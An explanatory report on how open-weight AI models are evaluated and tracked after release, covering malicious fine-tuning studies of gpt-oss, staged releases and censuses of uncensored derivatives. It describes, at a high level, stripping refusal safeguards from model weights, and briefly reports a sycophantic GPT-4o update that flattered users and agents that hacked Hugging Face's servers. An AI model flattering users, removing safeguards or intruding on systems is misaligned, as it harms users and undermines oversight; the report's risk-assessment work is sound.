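# Evaluating Open-Weight AI Models After Release: Who Tracks Modified Copies, New Capabilities and Harm

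## What open-weight models are and why testing continues after release

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, numbers called weights, anyone can download. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. A developer who publishes them has therefore published a working model, even if the training data and training code stay private, as they usually do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. "Open-weight" is therefore the more accurate name for such models, though many people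 still call them open source.

A model's weights are stored as a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists gpt-oss-120b, a language model released in August 2025, as having 116.8 billion weights in 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Anyone with the weights can run the model on private hardware, where no outsider sees the prompts or the answers. They can train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning, for example to improve it in a language it handles badly. They can merge it with another model of the same design, for example by averaging the two sets of weights. They can also compress it, most often by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. OpenAI had already stored most of gpt-oss-120b at about 4 bits per weight so that it would run on a single high-end graphics processor; at the more usual 16 bits, it would take up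 about 234 gigabytes and need three of them. They can then publish the result. A model made from released weights in any of these ways is a derivative, and a repackaged copy of an existing model, usually compressed to run on ordinary hardware, is a redistribution. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Some developers sell fine-tuning as part of that service, but customers never receive the weights, so they cannot run the model privately, merge it, compress it or publish the result.

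Downloading a model is easier than running it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes at least eight graphics processors, which cost at least $200,000 before servers. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Cost is a weaker barrier than these figures suggest, since people can rent processors by the hour. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that users can also leave the difficult work to others. A skilled team can strip the protections from a model once and publish the altered copy for everyone else.

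By late 2026 open-weight models are close to the best closed ones and in heavy use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) that Hugging Face, the best-known hosting platform, holds more than 3 million public models, and that the leading open ones match closed models' results on some benchmarks two to five months later but lag much further on scientific tasks. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. Consumers probably use closed models more. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* cites an analysis giving US models 81% of the app-download market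 in the third quarter of 2026. That figure sorts models by country, not openness, but the leading US apps run mostly on closed models.

### One release, from developer to application

The gpt-oss release shows how knowledge about a model scatters after its weights are published. Before August 2025, OpenAI held nearly all of it, having filtered hazardous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse harmful requests and run its own tests. On 5 August it put the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use or modification. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names more than a dozen launch partners, including cloud services such as Azure and AWS and tools such as Ollama and LM Studio that run models on a personal computer. From that day, OpenAI could see only what the public could see and whatever its partners chose to share.

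A hosting platform can see which accounts upload models, what those accounts write on the model's page, and how often the files are requested, but it cannot see what happens on a downloader's machine. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that Hugging Face counts web requests for particular files, so one person or automated process can register many times. A download also does not show that anyone used the model.

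The next group is the people who alter the model. OpenAI worked with early partners including Snowflake, the telecoms company Orange and AI Sweden on uses that ranged from hosting the models on the partners' own premises to fine-tuning them on specialised data. Many others are individuals. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, largely because of people who compress, adapt and republish other developers' models. People who modify a model know what they changed and what data they used, but they decide whether to document it. Nobody reads every model's page, since Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网.

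The chain ends with an application, such as a customer-service assistant built on a compressed, fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss. Its operator sees the users' conversations. If the operator rents the model from a hosting service, that service also handles the conversations and could in principle notice abuse. If someone runs the copy at home, no one else sees how it is used. The operator may not know what happened to the weights two steps earlier, and OpenAI does not know that the assistant exists. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that these long supply chains let any single participant introduce harmful behaviour and make it harder to establish who is accountable.

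### What a developer can take back

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate how open-weight models differ from closed ones. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

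OpenAI's pre-launch tests had missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Two days of real use exposed the problem, and every remedy then depended on OpenAI's control of the servers.

gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Had it shipped with a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. It could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines, and the model card says as much: after release the company can neither add protections nor "revoke access". Some weaker measures remain. Halting downloads slows the spread, and a better replacement can make a faulty model obsolete sooner, as the UK AI Security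 Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses control over user accounts as well as versions. When Anthropic found people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But Tse and colleagues observe that closed providers see little of what customers do with the answers, and that the fine-tuning services some of them sell can also override a model's protections. Open and closed models therefore differ in degree on monitoring, while the difference on withdrawal is close to absolute. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards.

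### Evaluation, elicitation, safeguards and marginal risk

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A simple example is to give the model the questions from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and count the correct answers.

A model's score depends heavily on how it is tested. With the same weights, gpt-oss-120b scores 50.4% on AIME 2025 with low reasoning effort and no tools, 92.5% with high effort and no tools, and 97.9% with high effort and tools. Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, through better prompts, tools, more computing or further training. Poor elicitation is especially harmful in tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score can make the model seem safer than it is.

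A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are trained into the weights. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to refuse requests for illicit advice. Others, such as a filter that scans answers for dangerous content, are separate programs that run alongside the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filter out. Refusal training takes slightly more work to remove, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

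Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If a new model can explain how a well-known piece of malware works, but a web search turns up the same explanation, that ability adds almost no marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did much to develop the concept and set out six steps for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An assessor specifies who might do what harm, and how; determines how much of that risk exists without open models; examines existing defences; presents evidence of what the release would add; judges how hard the added risk would be to defend against; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to existing research on misuse and found too little evidence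 to determine the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compared a deliberately misused gpt-oss with open-weight models already in circulation and concluded that it would not significantly advance what such models could do in biology. That comparison is fair for judging one release. But if every developer includes earlier models in the baseline, each release can look harmless while the total risk rises. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

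### The case for openness

Much of what makes these models hard to control also makes them useful. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient records there. Mozilla's examples include farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. Open weights also let smaller firms and public bodies build on strong models without depending on a handful of companies for access, prices and permitted uses.

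The main benefit of open weights for evaluation is that anyone can test the model. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims without asking permission. They can also inspect and alter the network, which much safety research requires and closed services rarely allow. A year later, they can retest exactly the same weights, whereas a developer may have changed or retired a closed model by then. According to 凤凰网's account of the Hugging Face report, three times as many papers in the most recent round of the three main machine-learning conferences used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize fund to outsiders who found new safety problems in its open-weight model gpt-oss.

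Open-weight models can also help defenders. After OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the guardrails on advanced closed models wrongly flagged their reverse engineering as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models let more people discover and repair vulnerabilities. CBS News also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Public weights bring in more testers, but a flaw those testers find stays in every copy whose owner does not install the fix.

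### What changes after release

The published file never changes. Three other things do, and each can make an accurate test result out of date.

People fine-tune, merge and compress copies of an open-weight model, and a test of the original does not cover these modified versions. Some people remove the safeguards on purpose to make an uncensored version. Others weaken the safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

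Methods for drawing out a model's capabilities also improve after its release. Testers in August 2025 measured gpt-oss with the prompts, tools and training techniques available then. Someone who later connects the same weights to better software, or finds a more efficient way to fine-tune them, may get more out of them than any test at release could show.

A model's risk also depends on the circumstances in which people use it. Tse and colleagues point out that a change in deployment can considerably alter a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same, as when a company builds a general-purpose model into a critical system. Changed circumstances can also reduce risk. A model that gives advice on pathogens becomes less dangerous if DNA suppliers begin screening every order, and an old model adds little to what an attacker already has once stronger models are widely available. *Beyond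 the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing advanced open-weight models, cautions that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety.

Engagement with a new open model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. However, the weights stay in circulation for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

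## What developers predict before release

A pre-release assessment predicts what harm a model's weights could enable once anyone can download them. Later events can confirm or contradict this prediction only if it is specific enough. Researchers could in principle check the claim that "a skilled team with a few million dollars could not turn this model into a useful guide for a novice making a known pathogen," whereas "this model is safe" is too vague to check. A checkable assessment names a capability, the people who might misuse it, the existing models or tools used for comparison, and the period the prediction covers. Few developers publish assessments this precise.

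### The gpt-oss study

The fullest public example comes from OpenAI. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers usually assessed open-weight releases by reporting how often a model refused harmful requests. That refusal rate describes only the published version, which a determined attacker will retrain. Before gpt-oss was released, the researchers therefore retrained it as an attacker might, a method they called malicious fine-tuning, and measured how dangerous it became.

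The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods. They tested only a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and retrained it only in biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third severe risk OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training would not change this.

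They judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The prediction therefore concerns both an expert who alters the model and a novice who then uses it.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while its score on a general science benchmark stayed about the same. They then trained one version for biology, giving it a web browser, and another for cybersecurity. They described the training only in outline and kept the altered weights private.

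The biology tests compared the altered model with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below High capability. The tests also compared the altered model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
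|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Unwritten know-how, in multiple-choice questions | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in procedures that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher |

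The altered model was strongest on written questions. The published gpt-oss scored about zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline. The altered version was weaker at troubleshooting laboratory work, and on ProtocolQA it stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's comparison.

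As a safeguard, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by putting the material back. They did not test this, and they list that omission among the reasons their estimate could be too low.

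Retraining improved the model much less in cybersecurity. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 of these and kept a professional-level set for the final test. The altered model's small gain on that set was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, all the models, including o3, scored zero without hints.

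The biology version had improved mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse the web. Neither change helped in cybersecurity, because the original gpt-oss never refused those tasks and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with hacking: the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Better software around the model could fix some of those faults, so the cybersecurity prediction is especially likely to go out of date. The researchers acknowledge that more elaborate software had already helped other models.

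Repeated attempts can also get more from the same model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but that someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI concluded from these results that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and that even a maliciously retrained copy stayed below the High threshold. The first conclusion has better support. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the models they compared it with, which should have exaggerated any lead, yet it still had little or no lead on most tests. TroubleshootingBench was the exception, and the researchers acknowledged that the release might add a little biological capability.

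The second conclusion depends on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, and altered gpt-oss was on average no better, so OpenAI placed gpt-oss below High too. But o3 was close to the High threshold, and in July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had begun treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Even a modest underestimate of gpt-oss's abilities could therefore matter, and the researchers gave several reasons to suspect one, including small training sets and simple tools. They also warned that small gains over successive releases could eventually reach High.

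The study gives no time period for either conclusion. It compares gpt-oss with models available in mid-2025 and adds that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

### METR's review

OpenAI invited outside experts to criticise the method before it ran the tests on gpt-oss. One group, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, saw an early draft of the study and results from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight as adopted and another, on risk thresholds, as partly addressed. OpenAI adopted most of the advice on drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six suggestions for additional tests.

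The review led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance, and to retest every model. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, with deliberate mistakes for the model to find. These changes mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests in use at the time but still fell short on ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought the ProtocolQA result could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High.

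METR also asked OpenAI what would lead it to rate a model High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it made such decisions through a holistic process, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can repeat some of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, but they cannot tell which score would prove the prediction wrong.

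The review was not fully independent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says that OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and the published study from its discussion of the thresholds, but that its conclusions did not change. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR notes in a footnote to its review that OpenAI did not ask it to consider people with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker. This may be the largest gap in the prediction. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The start-up intends no harm and may never test whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. Anyone could then download the model and build on that retraining.

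An assessor of a closed model can reasonably ask what one customer could do with a given budget. Once weights are published, however, successive teams can build on each other's work. A company might pay for expensive scientific training, a hobbyist might remove the refusals from the result, and a third person might compress it to run on a cheap machine. Each could stay within OpenAI's assumed limits, yet the final model could include far more work than any of them could afford alone.

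The excluded actors may not be much richer than the included ones. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, which is within the attacker's assumed budget. Failed experiments, data and staff would add a great deal, but the comparison suggests that the two groups differ more in know-how than in money for computing. A prediction about what one team can do with gpt-oss could therefore be correct even if a descendant of gpt-oss passed the threshold.

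### How rare such assessments are

The gpt-oss study has gaps, but it is unusual in making a prediction detailed enough to criticise. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper for the research institution RAND by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), argued that most testing practices suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open weights. It proposed four approaches for open-weight models (PE1 to PE4) and checked them against 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

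Casper, who also worked on the RAND paper, and colleagues studied what developers disclose. They chose the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models in 2025. They added image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. For each model, they recorded how much information its technical report or model card contained about five kinds of safety work.

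| Model and developer | Choosing training data for safety | Tests on deliberately altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron Nano (NVIDIA) | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | Dedicated section | No mention |
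| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep (LG AI Research) | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML) | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) | No mention | No mention |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (Stability AI) | No mention | No mention |
| FLUX (Black Forest Labs) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Wan2.x (Alibaba) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | No mention | No mention |
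| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | No mention | No mention |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | No mention | No mention |

None of the 16 mentioned the other three kinds of work: training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or making copies traceable. Casper and colleagues measured how much developers wrote, not how well they did the work. Several developers had published separate filters to accompany their models. Some may also have run tests without reporting them, but that leaves outsiders with no prediction to check.

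Governments could fill some of this gap by testing models themselves. But as of August 2026, the voluntary US programme of pre-release reviews apparently left out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

### Release zones

Newer proposals try to tie the assessment to a release decision. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full, because the risk remains broadly acceptable even if people make uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies. A model belongs in the yellow zone if the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as a staged release or access only for approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If it becomes clear after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, hosting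 platforms and other parties have to limit the damage.

Tse and colleagues recommend placing a model by weighing where people will use it, who might use it to cause harm, what it would let them do, and how well society could withstand the result. They divide potential users into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's. The fourth group includes people whom OpenAI's study left out. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to assume that someone in this group will retrain the model, and to retest the affected parts whenever the training, tools or form of release changes materially.

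A green label is therefore a demanding prediction, because it covers the model's derivatives as well as the original. It would also be hard to check, because the framework calls for an overall judgment and gives no numerical cut-off for combining the four factors. Two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. The framework also does not specify whose defences should count when assessing societal resilience. Countries differ in how well they screen DNA orders or patch their software, but published weights reach all of them at once.

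### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had tried a staged release before it published the framework. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI evidently underestimated how much that training would achieve.

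GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities. Two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.8% and 83.6%, which is effectively a tie on a single run. The closed models clearly led on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. They scored 78.0 and 76.5, against 54.4 for GLM-5.3.

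Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying weights. Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. How much delaying the weights helps defenders depends on how many flaws they repair before the release.

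Staging also lets a developer test its prediction before releasing the weights, and keep them private if the partners find something alarming. But vetted partners in a controlled environment may not do what an attacker would do with a private copy. Z.AI's model card reports no test on maliciously altered copies. It also does not state what level of capability would have stopped the release, so outsiders cannot tell how close GLM-5.3 came to that level.

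GLM-5.3 also shows how much a well-resourced team can improve an existing model. It has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from later training, which raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4. OpenAI's researchers had found almost no benefit from extra cybersecurity training on gpt-oss. The models and tests differ, and Z.AI has a developer's resources, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of a model's maximum capability that is based on limited retraining.

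Other developers now stage releases too. Thinking Machines, an American company, published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 but held back those of a smaller version until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Later that month, the company committed to robust safety testing and staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Although Inkling's release was more cautious, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

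### The predictions on record

The table below lists the claims about gpt-oss that later evidence could test. It also includes models whose documentation contains no comparable prediction. "None reported" means that the documents discussed above contain no predictions about deliberately altered copies. The developers may have made other safety claims or run tests they did not publish.

| Model | Prediction | Actor assumed | Compared with | Period |
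|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | Even after malicious retraining, it stays below High: no meaningful help for novices creating known threats | Expert team with a seven-figure computing budget, unable to build an equivalent model | o3 and human experts | None stated |
| gpt-oss-120b, cybersecurity | Even after malicious retraining, it stays below High | The same team | o3 | None stated |
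| gpt-oss-120b, added biological risk | Its release does not significantly advance what open-weight models can do | The same team | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | None stated |
| GLM-5.3 | None reported; the model card gives capability scores only | None stated | GLM-5.2 and leading open and closed models, on capability only | None stated |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Nemotron Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 | None reported | – | – | – |
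| Stable Diffusion 1.x, FLUX, Wan2.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo, LTX-Video | None reported | – | – | – |

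## Finding and tracing modified copies

OpenAI's prediction about gpt-oss covers copies that other people modify, so checking it requires finding those copies. Nobody keeps a register of them, so researchers search hosting platforms and use names, descriptions and sometimes the weights to work out what each upload is and which model it came from.

Researchers looking for modified copies cannot run every model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, put the number of language models on Hugging Face at 700,000 in June 2024 and the time to install each at ten minutes or more. One machine would need over 13 years just to install them all. A census therefore relies mostly on what uploaders write about their models.

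### How a census works

The most detailed census so far is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It covers uncensored derivatives published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and the programs people have built on them.

The team first searched for 43 keywords that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that do so only in some contexts. The keywords included Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Some uploaders avoid such words, so the team also went through everything published by 15 accounts known to produce many of these models. Together, the searches found 17,727 candidate repositories. A repository is a page with its attached files, and usually holds one model.

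GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and discarded 5,367 (30%) as false hits. For instance, a filter trained to recognise uncensored output could match the same keywords as an uncensored model. The other 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 redistributions of such models, 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

Metadata on the repositories' pages was enough to link all but 777 of them to the model family they came from. Most of those 777 were redistributions under invented names. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed close to half since. 10a Labs attributes the change mainly to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to any preference for Chinese models.

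The team searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for applications. Of 44,705 candidates, 1,643 used or recommended an uncensored model. The team classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that requires a model without safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous, since a chatbot or a document tool can serve malicious or legitimate purposes. The labels reflect the code's apparent purpose and are not evidence that anyone used it to cause harm. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's version of a bookmark. They averaged about seven each, so most probably had a small audience.

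### Why copies outlast their makers

There were 8,164 redistributions and 3,471 originals, or about 2.4 repackaged copies per original. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 redistributions by other people, or more than nine each, while everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two.

If Hugging Face deletes an original with the average number of copies, the producer's page disappears, but two or three compressed copies that can run on a laptop remain under other accounts. Deleting the producer's whole account would usually change little, because only 24% of producers also redistribute. Some copies are also on other sites, which Hugging Face does not control.

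Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 4,205 of the 8,164 redistributions, or 52%, whereas 61% of producers had published only one model. Removing those three accounts would take down far more models than removing three typical producers, but it would leave 3,959 redistributions and nearly all the originals, which anyone could compress again. It would also remove much unrelated work, since one of the accounts hosts more than 26,000 models, few of which are uncensored.

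After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 uncensored redistributions. 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere but does not count them. It also makes the broader claim that removing producers barely reduces supply. That is plausible given how the copies are spread, but nobody has measured how many copies remain after a removal.

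It is also unclear how many people download the compressed copies. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that they made up 47.5% of uncensored repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would make the redistributors less important than their share of repositories suggests. But Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and set aside about a third of the repositories because their labels were unclear. The 10.1% figure is also hard to reconcile with the article's finding that a single account, which 10a Labs ranks as the largest redistributor, had 21.5% of all recorded downloads.

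Production sped up after November 2025, when an automated tool reduced a job for specialists to a single command. Producers published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of accounts that had produced at least one original rose from about 640 to 1,055.

The tool may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for a little over half of the new originals, so about 150 a month came from other or unidentified methods, still well above the 22-month average of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, because a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them. The 22-month average could also hide growth that was already under way.

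The pattern was different for applications. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, but the acceleration began months before the tool appeared. 10a Labs links the acceleration to catalogues that let users install a ready-to-run model with one command. If that is right, ease of installation has so far mattered more to developers than the number of uncensored models available.

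### Three counts of different things

Two earlier studies produced totals that look similar to 10a Labs' but measure something else.

| Census | Total | How the researchers found them | What they counted | Check on the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608, up to September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | Repositories of text models, redistributions included | None on the full list; 20 selected models tested |
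| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Links to known uncensored models and datasets | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 84 sampled models, all uncensored |
| 10a Labs | 12,360, January 2024 to March 2026 | Keywords, known accounts and sorting by GPT-5 | Repositories, including redistributions, merges and datasets | None |

Sokhansanj identified repositories by keyword alone, and some keywords were broad. One was "roleplay", which also describes interactive fiction models with unaltered safeguards. The 8,608 repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts, and five of those accounts received 60.6% of the recorded downloads.

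To find uncensored models, Lin and colleagues built a network of 17,104 models, linking each one to the models and datasets it came from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 171 datasets as either uncensored or not, then trained a program to spread those labels along the links. If someone had fine-tuned an uncensored model on a dataset known to be toxic, the program could classify the result as uncensored even if its page did not mention safeguards, so it could find models that a keyword search would miss.

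Lin and colleagues then checked 84 of the models by hand, and all 84 were uncensored. A random sample of that size with no errors implies, at 95% confidence, that at least 96% of the 11,598 models fit the definition. The check does not measure how many uncensored models the program missed. The definition is also broad enough to include Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without safeguards. It is the most downloaded model on the list, with over 19 million downloads. Nobody had removed anything from it, so it is not an uncensored derivative as 10a Labs uses the term.

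10a Labs' count uses the narrower definition, but the team did not check by hand how often GPT-5 wrongly accepted or rejected a repository. Such errors can be common. When Sokhansanj had five language models sort the same 300 chatbot answers into six categories, their agreement with hand labels ranged from 57% to 99%. GPT-5 did best, which is encouraging, but judging repository descriptions is a different task.

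The totals use different definitions, so the rise from 8,608 to 12,360 does not measure growth. They are also not counts of distinct models, since several repositories can hold the same weights in different packaging.

All three censuses also leave out copies that people keep to themselves or pass on directly. 10a Labs did not search other platforms such as the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee. That gap could matter, because Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other platforms. All of these methods can miss a derivative with a bland name and an empty description. They can also miss one that lost its safeguards by accident during harmless fine-tuning, because its maker has no reason to mention the loss.

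### Declared parents

A list of derivatives is more useful if it also records which model each one came from. When someone finds a flaw in a base model, these records show which descendants to retest. Knowing the base model also helps with some tests. For example, according to the 2026 paper *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, one method for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) works less well without the base model's weights.

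Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent model, but the field is optional and nobody verifies the entry. According to *modelDNA* (2026), more than 60% of the platform's models have no documented parent. Even honest uploaders can omit the parent or name the wrong one, and someone else who re-uploads the model may drop the information.

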